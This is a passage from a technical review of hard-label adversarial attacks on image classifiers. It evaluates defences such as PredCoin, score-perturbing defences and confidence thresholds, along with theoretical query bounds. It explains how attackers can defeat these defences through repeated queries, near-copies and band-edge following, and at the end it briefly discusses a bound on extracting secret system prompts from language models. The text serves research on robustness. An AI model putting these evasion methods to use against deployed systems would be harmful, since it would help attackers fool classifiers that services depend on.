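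This is useful evidence, particularly because the search for a suitable step uses the model's scores, which a hard-label attacker can't see. But the explanation is less convincing than the result. An attacker left with 6% of the directions can keep drawing more, and would get a true answer about once every 17 tries. Larger steps also need not ruin the estimate, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with PopSkipJump's much longer probes. The test therefore shows that this version of the attack fails, but a version that kept drawing directions until it had enough usable ones might succeed.

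### Repeating each probe

The second attack submits k identical copies of every probe. PredCoin's protection weakened as k increased, and from k = 5 the coin tosses no longer created enough uncertainty to disrupt the estimate.

Repeating a query can reveal whether the detector has flagged the picture. An unflagged picture gets the same label every time, whereas five queries of a flagged one return identical labels with a probability of only 1/16. This is consistent with the proof, because no number of repeats can reveal which of two equally likely labels has the higher score.

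The detector always makes the same decision about the same picture, so the flagged band has sharp edges that an attacker can follow instead of the real boundary. Outside the near edge, the answer is always the right label, and just inside it, the answer is wrong half the time. The paper's printed rule for combining the k answers appears to contain a mistake, but Guo and colleagues say the attack moves towards the detector's own decision boundary and ends at pictures that succeed half the time. Both details fit an attack that treats a probe as mislabelled if any of its copies gets a wrong label.

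The invented classifier shows why the proof doesn't prevent this. The near edge of its strip passes through (3.5, 0). Suppose HSJA probes four points, each 0.1 from there. The points (3.6, 0) and (3.5, 0.1) lie in the strip, so their answers average zero. The points (3.4, 0) and (3.5, −0.1) lie outside and always get the right label, so the attack reverses their directions. The expected average is (0.25, 0.25), which has the same direction as without the strip but half the length.

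At such an edge, HSJA needs only about three times as many probes as it would on an undefended boundary, even with one answer per probe. This is again a calculation, which assumes a flat edge and HSJA's usual subtraction of the mean answer. The attacker needs repeats mainly to find the edge, because a random label during the binary search would usually send the search into the middle of the band. If the attacker submits five copies of each point and treats the point as safe only when all five labels are correct, they will mistake a flagged point for a safe one only once in 32 times. An attacker who wants a picture that always gets the wrong label can follow the direction found at the near edge to the far side of the band.

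Chen and colleagues suggested a related defence in the original HSJA paper, in which the model returns "unknown" for low-confidence pictures. This would widen the boundary and might stop attacks that need answers close to it. Guo and colleagues reject the idea because it fails against untargeted attacks. The same objection applies to PredCoin once the attacker repeats queries, because disagreement among the answers identifies a flagged picture as clearly as the word "unknown" would.

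One of the PredCoin paper's two replies to the repeat attack is that a system can easily detect identical pictures arriving together. But PredCoin keeps no record of earlier queries. A system that stored them to catch repeats would be a different defence, with the weaknesses that PredCoin was designed to avoid.

The other reply, that the resulting pictures work only half of the time, matters only against an attacker with very few attempts. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who resubmits the same picture and needs only one wrong label. If PredCoin flags the picture, five submissions produce at least one wrong label 97% of the time. Lucas and colleagues call this effect the "Nag Factor".

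Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier. Its accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 noisy copies in each vote. Accuracy stayed constant for a version that used the same noise every time.

### Replacing the coin with a fixed rule

Guo and colleagues also propose a countermeasure that gives identical pictures identical answers. For a flagged picture, the system adds up the outputs of the network's first layer and checks the last digit of the total. It returns the second label if the digit is even and the top label if it is odd. Guo and colleagues expect the digit to be even about half of the time, with no pattern that an attacker could use.

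In their tests, repeating queries no longer helped the attacker at any value of k. The defence performed about as well as the coin against HSJA at both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances and against SignFlip at ℓ∞ distance, but SignFlip at ℓ2 distance still did well. The defence lost about 1.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.71 on ImageNet, compared with 1.16 and 6.31 for the coin.

Exact copies had to fail, because the rule gives them all the same answer. A better test would use near-copies, each differing from the previous one by one brightness level in one pixel. This change hardly affects the scores, so the detector should flag all the near-copies or none, but it will often change the last digit of a long sum. The attacker would then see the same mixture of answers as with the coin.

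The defender can't avoid this by choosing a rule that ignores tiny changes. HSJA's own probes around a boundary point differ from one another by tiny amounts. If they all had the same parity, their answers would be either all true or all reversed, so the estimate would point in either the right direction or the opposite one, and the attacker could try both. To disrupt HSJA, the rule therefore has to respond to tiny changes, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity by querying near-copies.

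Other defences can work well with a fixed rule. Lucas and colleagues removed the randomness from three defences and attacked them with full access to the models. Smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as the random version once the vote included about five noisy copies. A defence based on an energy model, which nudges pictures towards ones typical of its training data, was nearly unaffected. DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, kept 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random version, but returned to 88% when it alternated between three noise patterns. Most of the protection in these defences came from averaging over noisy copies or cleaning the picture. PredCoin does neither, and depends entirely on the attacker being unable to interpret the answers.

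A fixed rule also changes which adversarial examples exist. About half of the pictures inside the flagged band now have a permanently wrong label, including many on the side of the boundary where the network is right. In the invented example, the distance from the original to the nearest picture that always gets a wrong label falls from 2.4 to about 2.1. On ImageNet, a loss of 6.71 points means that at least 13.4% of ordinary pictures are flagged although the network's top label is correct. Roughly half of these get a wrong label every time. The rest get the right label, but almost any tiny change has an even chance of making it wrong. The defence therefore creates adversarial examples, in the ordinary sense, extremely close to the original pictures.

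### What "certifiable" can mean here

The best argument for calling PredCoin certifiable is that Guo and colleagues explain what they mean by the term. They use it because "analytical reasoning" supports the way PredCoin disrupts the direction estimate, and they claim robustness only against named attacks. The central step of their reasoning, that the coin completely hides which side of the boundary a query is on within the flagged band, is correct. No one has proved as much for noise added to every query.

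By 2021, "certified" in this field already meant having an existence certificate like the one from Cohen and colleagues. PredCoin has no such certificate, and its accuracy losses show that none is possible at level 1/2 for many ordinary pictures. It doesn't have a query-bound guarantee either, because PredCoin's proof doesn't limit what an attacker can learn from missed probes, the edges of the band or unflagged pictures. Guo and colleagues proved a result only about HSJA's direction estimate, on the condition that the detector catches every probe, and their own repeat attack got around the defence by sending five copies of each query.

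## Randomising only the answers a model is unsure of

PredCoin reduces accuracy because it gives some ordinary users the second-best label. A defence can avoid this loss by changing only the confidence scores and never the labels. Several defences from 2026 do this, and they work well against score-based attacks. They have no effect on hard-label attacks, because the attacker sees only the labels, which these defences leave unchanged.

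If a defence returns the same top label as the undefended model for every possible input, a hard-label attack that makes the same random choices against both will end with the same picture after the same number of queries. The first query is the same in both runs, so the first answer is too. The attacker chooses each later query from the earlier answers, so the queries and answers keep matching until the budget runs out.

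This holds for every hard-label attack, including those not yet invented. A defence that preserves labels could help only by doing something other than answering queries, such as closing the attacker's account. This explains why the score-altering defence in Nguyen and colleagues' tests gave no protection against SignFlip.

### Three defences that disturb only the scores

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the model's raw scores by a new random number for each query, before the model converts them to percentages. Two classes with raw scores of 3 and 1 would normally get 88% and 12%. Multiplying the scores by 0.5 gives 73% and 27%, and multiplying them by 10 gives practically 100% and 0%. The multiplier is always positive, so the order of the classes never changes.

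Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, change the top class's lead over the runner-up. They divide the possible leads into intervals of width w. Within each interval, narrow strips alternate between a line that rises with the true lead and one that falls, so the attacker can't tell whether a smaller displayed lead means progress. On the falling line, the displayed lead is

b + h(w − e),

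where b is the start of the interval, e is how far the true lead is past it, and h is 0.3. Since e is always less than w, the displayed lead stays above zero and the top class stays on top. The rising line is never below the falling one, so it keeps the label too.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses no randomness. For each query, it calculates altered scores whose apparent slope leads the attacker away from the true slope. Occasionally this puts another class on top, and the system then swaps the two classes' scores to restore the original top class.

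The table shows how often the score-based Square attack succeeded on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05.

| Defence | Network | Query budget | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 48.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% |

All three defences leave clean accuracy unchanged, but they make the confidence scores less reliable for people who use them. Random Logit Scaling, for example, raised the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a CIFAR-10 network from 2.7% to about 4%.

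An attacker who meets one of these defences can ignore the scores. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't work against hard-label attacks, but argue that such attacks need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. That argument is out of date, since DPAttack needed a median of 36 queries on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. Adding any of the three defences to that network would not change that figure.

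Fu and colleagues prove that a standard score-based attack succeeds against a randomised version of their defence with probability at most p^⌊(w − ε)/ε⌋, however many queries it makes. Here p is the chance of landing on the rising line, and ε limits how much one step can change the lead. With w = 6, ε = 0.5 and p = 1/2, the bound is about 0.05%. But the proof assumes an attacker who keeps a change only when the displayed lead shrinks, so the bound doesn't apply to hard-label attackers, who don't use the lead.

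### Using confidence to choose which labels to change

A defence against hard-label attacks has to change some labels. Changing them for ordinary images reduces accuracy, so the defender needs a rule that picks out an attacker's queries and few others. PredCoin trains a detector for this. A simpler rule is to randomise the answer only when the model's confidence, meaning its score for the top class, falls below a threshold.

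The top two classes tie at the decision boundary, so neither can score above 50%. Any threshold above 50% therefore catches every query close enough to the boundary. A lower threshold can miss some, such as a picture that scores 45% for "cat" and 45% for "dog".

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every class's score when the model's confidence is below a threshold. On ImageNet, a threshold of 0.3 lowered accuracy on the 50,000 validation images by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network, compared with 6.31 for PredCoin. The loss is smaller partly because the threshold is too low to add noise to two-way ties. Thresholds above 0.6, which do add noise to them, lower accuracy by nearly 5 points.

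In targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet pictures, the defence cut the success rates of HSJA, Sign-OPT and the Boundary Attack from 100% to zero. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.7, HSJA still succeeded on 7% of pictures and Sign-OPT on none.

The size of the noise probably explains much of the ImageNet result. Suppose the top class scores 29% and the other 999 classes share the rest evenly. The largest of 999 noise values is typically about 0.32, so the system returns an unrelated label about 60% of the time. This seriously hinders an attacker who needs one particular label, but an attacker who will accept any wrong label only has to push the confidence below 0.3, because the defence's own noise then produces the wrong label.

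Aithal and Li also offer a calculation to show that the defence should reduce accuracy only slightly. They reason that a 1,000-class network almost always mislabels a picture already if the right class scores below 32%, so randomising the answer loses nothing. The measured losses are better evidence, because the calculation contradicts itself. For a picture whose right class scores 30%, it assumes that no wrong class scores above 0.07%, then gives one of them about 35% to bring the total to 100%.

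### Adding a threshold to existing defences

*Closing the Gap*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, applies the same idea to any defence that works on a finished model. For a base defence D and a threshold τ, the system returns

D's answer if the confidence is below τ, and the model's ordinary answer otherwise.

The defence is always off at τ = 0 and always on at τ = 1. The method first rescales the confidence so that, for example, the model correctly labels about 80% of the pictures to which it gives 80% confidence.

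The paper supports the idea with two propositions. One is that training encourages high confidence, because the training penalty is lowest when the model assigns 100% to the right class. This doesn't prove that the model will be confident about new pictures, but measurements support that conclusion. On CIFAR-10, 90% of correctly labelled test pictures had confidence above 90%. On CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, 80% had confidence above 50%.

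The other proposition states that confidence is at most 50% during an attack's binary search, but the proof shows this only for the point where the two labels tie. In the paper's example, the search passes through a picture that scores 69% for "cat" before it reaches a tie at 44%. The propositions help explain why the threshold separates many attack queries from ordinary pictures, but they don't prove any limit on what an attacker can learn from the randomised answers.

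The experiments used three base defences: Random Noise Defense, random cropping and JPEG compression. The networks were a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (95% clean accuracy) and ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 (60%) and ImageNet (81%). The experiments used PopSkipJump to attack the two random defences. Random answers easily defeat SurFree, so the experiments used it against JPEG compression, which always gives the same answer for the same picture.

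All attacks were untargeted, with 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 3 on the two CIFAR datasets, and 40,000 queries and a limit of 21 on ImageNet. The tests covered eleven thresholds from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is the share of initially correct pictures on which the attack fails. It comes from only 100 pictures per setting, whereas clean accuracy comes from the full test sets.

### What the threshold gained

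The next table shows selected results for random noise against PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10.

| Noise ν | Threshold τ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 95% | 47% |
| 0.02 | 1 (always on) | 94% | 53% |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 94% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 1 (always on) | 82% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.07 | 1 (always on) | 65% | 60% |
| 0.07 | 0.8 | 93% | 51% |

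*Closing the Gap* illustrates the problem with a noise level of 0.07, which without a threshold gains 13 points of robust accuracy and loses 30 points of clean accuracy. At this level, noise alone makes the network mislabel about three in ten of the pictures it used to get right, so robust accuracy can't go much above 70%. The example is also unfavourable, since noise of 0.05 on every query gains 24 points of robust accuracy and loses only 13 points of clean accuracy.

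A fairer comparison holds clean accuracy fixed. At 94%, the best robust accuracy is 53% without a threshold and 62% with one, which is the 9-point gain the paper reports for CIFAR-10. With only 100 pictures, though, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and the 62% is the best of dozens of settings. Moving the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 hardly changes the defence, yet robust accuracy falls to 55%.

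There is also reason to doubt that the threshold itself improved robustness here. Close to the boundary, the model's confidence is below 0.97 on every query, so the attacker sees the same noisy answers as without a threshold. Further away, the answers become exact, which should help the attacker if anything. A threshold mainly helps by preserving clean accuracy. At a noise level of 0.05, lowering τ from 1 to 0.8 recovers 12 points of clean accuracy but loses 12 points of robust accuracy.

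The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100. Cropping images from 32 to 27 pixels across when the model's confidence was below 0.6 raised robust accuracy from 17% to 37% and lowered clean accuracy from 60% to 58%. Other crop sizes at that threshold gave robust accuracy between 21% and 37%. Cropping every image to 27 pixels raised robust accuracy to 46% but cut clean accuracy to 50%.

PopSkipJump seems to have been unusually weak in these tests. With no defence in place, it failed on 97% of ImageNet pictures at a distance limit of 21, whereas Chen and colleagues' HSJA had reached a median distance of 0.84 with half as many queries. The 97% failure rate left little room for noise to improve robust accuracy, and a noise level of 0.05 on every query lowered it to 91%. PopSkipJump's 47% failure rate against an undefended CIFAR-10 network is also surprisingly high for a limit of 3, since HSJA's median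 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries.

The paper's largest gain is against the SurFree attack. JPEG compression at quality 50, with a threshold τ of 0.5, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21% to 55% without lowering clean accuracy. This defence doesn't randomise answers, and its results are unstable. At the same threshold, other compression levels gave robust accuracies between 26% and 52%, with no clear trend. On CIFAR-100 at quality 85, robust accuracy was 85% at τ = 0.97, 49% at 0.99 and 85% at 1, while clean accuracy stayed at 56%. The small sample can't explain swings of that size, so the attack must have behaved very differently from run to run.

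At about 91% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had 83% robust accuracy against PopSkipJump, compared with 43% for cropping with a threshold. Against SurFree, adversarial training did worse than JPEG compression with a threshold, at 76% compared with 84%.

### Who loses accuracy

Pictures with confidence above the threshold get the model's ordinary answer, so accuracy is lost only on pictures that the model labels correctly but with low confidence. On ImageNet, a fifth of correctly labelled pictures have a confidence below 50%, which is about 16% of all pictures. With a threshold of 0.5 and noise of 0.05, clean accuracy fell from 81% to 79%, equivalent to roughly one in eight of these low-confidence correct answers.

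Adding noise to every query lowered accuracy to 76%, so the threshold avoided more than half of the loss. It did not help with pictures the model is unsure of, because they get the same noise either way. As with PredCoin, the loss is therefore uneven across users.

### Confident wrong answers

Like PredCoin, a threshold does nothing about adversarial examples that the model mislabels with high confidence. *Closing the Gap* describes this as "optimistically treating high-confidence samples as non-adversarial".

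Such pictures need not be much further away than the boundary. On the CIFAR-10 network that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, the median gap between the top two raw scores was 14.4. Suppose this gap shrinks steadily to zero at the boundary, then grows at the same rate in favour of the wrong class. If only two classes are in contention, confidence reaches 80% at a gap of 1.4 and 97% at a gap of 3.5. The attacker would then have to go about 10% further than the boundary to pass a threshold of 0.8, and about 24% further to pass one of 0.97. This rough calculation ignores the rescaling of confidence, but it suggests that the threshold adds only modestly to the distance.

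Neither defence therefore has an existence certificate, and neither paper claims one. The defences also lack a query-bound guarantee, since no proof limits what an attacker can achieve with a given number of queries. Both are empirical defences, so their value depends on how hard attackers tried to break them.

The two tests that Aithal and Li call adaptive changed only the query limit and the attack's step size. Raising the limit from 10,000 to 10 billion queries had little effect. At 1,000 queries a second, 10 billion queries would take nearly four months per picture, so the attacks had probably stalled long before reaching the limit. None of the attacks repeated queries to average out the noise.

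PopSkipJump does allow for random answers, which makes it a better test. But it assumes the same flip rate along the whole search line, whereas a threshold makes answers random only in the middle. An attacker who knew about the threshold could submit each picture several times and aim for the far side of the uncertain region, where the wrong label comes back every time. *Closing the Gap* doesn't test this attack.

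Neither paper tests an attack like DPAttack, which may reach confident wrong labels so early that the defence never switches on. DPAttack's success against output noise doesn't settle whether it would beat this defence, because its images were about 29 from the originals in ℓ2 distance, beyond the limit of 21 in *Closing the Gap*.

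## Lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs

The closest theoretical work to a general guarantee on the number of queries an attack needs is *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020). It examines how many queries an attacker must make to perform about as well as one who knows the whole model.

### An attacker who knows everything except the training set

Głuch and Urbanke consider tasks with two classes that never overlap. The game has three steps:

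1. The defender draws m training examples at random, keeps them secret and trains a classifier f on them.
2. The attacker submits up to q inputs, one at a time, and sees the label of each.
3. The attacker commits to a plan, which fixes where to move every possible input, by at most a distance r.

The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the training algorithm, the true labels and how inputs are distributed. Only the training examples and any random choices made during training are hidden. The attacker succeeds if the plan fools f on at least half as many inputs as the best plan made with full knowledge of f. For example, if the best plan fools f on 60% of inputs, the attacker's plan must fool it on at least 30%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q with which some attacker succeeds for at least 99% of training sets.

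*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) gives an earlier, stricter definition, in which the attacker must find an adversarial example for every input in a given set that has one.

Only the training is random. Once trained, f always gives the same input the same label, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. The training examples must stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could train an identical copy of f and would need no queries.

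### Counting the attacker's plans

Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any single plan can defeat, and let κ be the failure rate allowed to the attacker. The main theorem is

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

The proof is a counting argument. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead to at most 2^q different plans. Each plan defeats at most a share s of the classifiers, so together they defeat at most 2^q · s. The attacker has to defeat a share of 1 − κ, and solving for q gives the bound.

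If training can produce many different decision boundaries, a plan that works against one will fail against most others, so s is small. Głuch and Urbanke describe such boundaries as having high entropy. The attacker then has to find out which boundary training produced.

The bound can be far too low, because it allows for every answer ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. In the first section's example of a secret disc, each guess has at most a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the disc. With κ = 1%, the theorem guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 20 queries, while the true number is close to a million because a miss rules out hardly any positions.

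### Nearest neighbours on two lines

One of the paper's examples is a classifier that gives each point the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel lines in the plane, one for each class. Suppose the lines are 3 apart and 10,000 long, with 10,000 training examples scattered at random along each, and that the attacker can move a point by 0.3.

Errors arise where the training examples on one line leave a long gap. A point in the middle of a gap of length g on the upper line, once moved down by 0.3, is 2.7 from the lower line and √((g/2)² + 0.09) from the nearest examples on the upper line. If an example on the lower line is directly below the point, the label becomes wrong once g exceeds 5.37. About 47 gaps on each line are that long.

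An attacker who finds one of these gaps learns nothing about the others, because each label depends only on nearby examples. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples if the lines are far enough apart.

For this result, however, the attacker must get close to the maximum, not just reach half of it. Under the usual rule, the query complexity would be zero, because an attacker could succeed without any queries by moving every point 0.3 straight towards the other line. By a rough calculation that ignores gaps in the opposite line, this fools the classifier on 0.47% of points, compared with 0.57% for an attacker who knows every training example.

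The number of queries an attack needs also depends heavily on the classifier. If the defender instead separates the two classes with a straight line, the attacker can locate the line with two binary searches, regardless of the number of training examples.

### Higher accuracy gives a higher bound, slowly

Another theorem connects the bound to clean accuracy. Let δ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs and η the share of inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could exploit. Suppose also that, over random training sets, no point within the attacker's reach is mislabelled with a probability above Cδ, for some constant C. Then

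q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

Accuracy and security therefore improve together, whereas most of the defences described so far trade one for the other. But halving the error rate adds only one query to the bound. With C = 1 and η = 1/2, an error rate of 1% guarantees that the attacker needs at least 5 queries. A guarantee of 1,000 queries would require an error rate of about 10⁻³⁰².

Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to a small network that separates two spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Earlier researchers had trained it on a million examples and estimated its error rate at 10⁻²⁰, yet an attacker with full knowledge could fool it on half of all inputs. With C = 1, the bound is 64 queries.

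C is probably much larger, though. The network's boundary lies between the spheres, so pushing a point outwards from the inner sphere moves it closer to the boundary and makes it much more likely to be mislabelled. Suppose the boundary's distance from the centre varies with direction, following a bell curve centred on 1.15. An error rate of 10⁻²⁰ at radius 1 then implies an error rate of about 0.1% at radius 1.1, which lowers the bound from 64 queries to 8.

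Głuch and Urbanke also analyse a simplified version in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere. The attacker then needs a number of queries proportional to the dimension, and Głuch and Urbanke describe an attack that needs no more. It queries random points, averages the mislabelled ones to find the direction of the cap, and moves every input in that direction.

### Why the bounds don't cover deployed networks

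A defender has to know s to use the main theorem, and nobody can calculate s for a deep network. The success of surrogate attacks, which reuse one network's adversarial examples against another, suggests that s is often large. If one plan works against half of the networks that training could have produced, the theorem guarantees only that an attack needs at least one query.

Głuch and Urbanke's definition also requires the attacker to have a plan for the whole distribution, whereas hard-label attacks such as HSJA and its successors use all their queries on one image. In the two-line example, an attacker targeting one vulnerable point can test a few small perturbations of it directly, so a bound that grows with the training set does not protect that point.

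An attacker does not always need to reconstruct the boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers for which one of the two classes occupies a convex region, as in a simple spam filter. Reconstructing that region can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, but finding a nearly minimal change that evades the classifier takes only polynomially many, at least when the size of a change is measured by adding up the changes to each feature.

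A defender can also add a secret deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that combines smoothing with a random division of the input space and works with any classifier for two separated classes. An attack on it needs at least a constant times D/(r√d) queries, where D is the distance between the classes, r is the size of the change to the input, and d is the number of dimensions. For an ImageNet-sized picture, √d is about 388, so if the constant is 1, a guarantee against 1,000 queries covers only changes smaller than D/388,000. The theorem also allows the error rate to double, which would raise an ordinary ResNet-50's from 24% to 48%.

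### Can a random mixture beat every fixed classifier?

Related theorems cover defences that randomise each answer. The defender chooses several classifiers and a probability for each. The attacker, who knows all of this, then chooses how to change the input. The system then draws the classifier that will answer, and the attacker can't see or influence the draw. The adversarial risk is the average probability of a wrong label when the attacker makes the best possible change to each input. These theorems are not query bounds, because they allow the attacker unlimited queries before choosing the change.

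Suppose pushing a picture to the left fools classifier A, pushing it to the right fools classifier B, and no single push fools both. Either classifier alone has a risk of 1 on this picture. If the system tosses a fair coin to choose between them, any push works at most half the time, so the risk is 1/2.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula:

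risk of the mixture = average risk of its classifiers − average matching penny gap.

The gap for one input is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool separately, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single change to the input can fool at once. In the example, it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The gap is named after matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses.

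Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that randomly choosing between two classifiers helps if and only if the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both at once exceeds the difference between their risks. The best mixture then uses each classifier with equal probability. If the risks are 50% and 54% and that share is 10%, this equal mixture lowers the risk to 47%. It can never reduce the risk below half that of the worse classifier. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a similar pattern for attackers who reverse-engineer a classifier through queries, where the best policy tends to be either uniform randomisation or none.

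Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had earlier proved a more general result for two-class tasks, that for every deterministic classifier, some mixture of classifiers does strictly better against the best attack. They also proved that no deterministic classifier and attack can each be the best reply to the other, so a defender who adapts to one attack is always vulnerable to a different one.

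Both theorems assume that the attacker's objective includes a penalty, either for each input changed or for the average size of the changes. Suppose that the penalty for changing an input is 0.2 and the mixture uses its second classifier 10% of the time. Fooling only that classifier gains the attacker 0.1, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker leaves the input unchanged. The second classifier can therefore correct some of the first one's weaknesses without making its own worth attacking.

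Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture for CIFAR-10. It had 80% clean accuracy and 55% accuracy under a white-box attack, compared with 83% and 42% for adversarial training alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that two teams, including their own, later broke it with stronger attacks.

Without the penalty, the result reverses for two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomised two-class classifier, some deterministic one has equal or lower adversarial risk. The deterministic classifier returns label 1 whenever the randomised one does so with probability above some threshold. If the randomised classifier adds noise to every query, the deterministic one is a smoothed classifier that takes a vote, though its threshold may differ from one half.

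In one of their examples, the best linear classifiers have a risk of 1/3, while using a fair coin to choose between two of them gives a risk of 1/4. The theorem replaces the coin with one of two deterministic rules, which return label 1 if either classifier does, or only if both do. The risks of these two rules average 1/4. Since every deterministic classifier's risk in this example is a multiple of 1/6, at least one of the rules must have a risk of 1/6 or less. Randomising helped in this example only because the defender had considered only linear classifiers.

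### With three classes, a coin toss can help

The reversal doesn't extend to more than two classes. Suppose three pictures of different classes are each at a distance of 1 from the other two, and an attacker can move a picture by up to 0.55. The attacker can then reach a small shared region from both pictures in each pair, but can't reach any point from all three. A deterministic classifier must pick one label at every point of a shared region, so it can protect at most one of the three pictures, and its risk is at least 2/3. A system that tosses a coin between the two relevant labels in each shared region has a risk of 1/2, and it always labels the three original pictures correctly.

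Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several distributions on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk. They also identify three conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help.

This gives some theoretical support for PredCoin's coin toss between the top two labels, but only against an attacker who can't keep resubmitting the same altered picture. A defender can remove that limitation by fixing the random draws in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for doing this that keeps the original randomised classifier's performance.

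### Query bounds since 2021

No published query bound seems to cover a practical image classifier at its normal accuracy, whether or not its answers are random. Randomised smoothing implies a bound that holds for any number of queries, but only within its certified radius and with the loss of accuracy described earlier. Some recent guarantees help the attacker instead, such as the one Hong and colleagues prove for their attack.

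*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) proves that an attacker can efficiently reconstruct a simple kind of neural network from its answers. As possible future work, the paper suggests that adding the right noise to the answers might make this provably hard, and that a service could then use lower bounds to decide how many queries to allow each user.

The most direct recent attempt at a general bound is for language models. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) consider an attacker who wants to learn a hidden fact, such as a secret system prompt, with an error probability of at most ε. They state that if each answer reveals at most I bits about the fact, the attacker needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries.

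The formula can't be true in general. If the fact is a single yes or no and one answer from the model gives it correctly, one query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of ten for an error probability of 0.1%. The separate bound for a secret with K equally likely values, ((1 − ε)log₂K − 1)/I, follows from a standard inequality in information theory and doesn't have this problem, but it applies to attackers who must recover the whole secret. A hard-label attacker needs only one picture with a wrong label, and may find it while knowing very little about the rest of the model.
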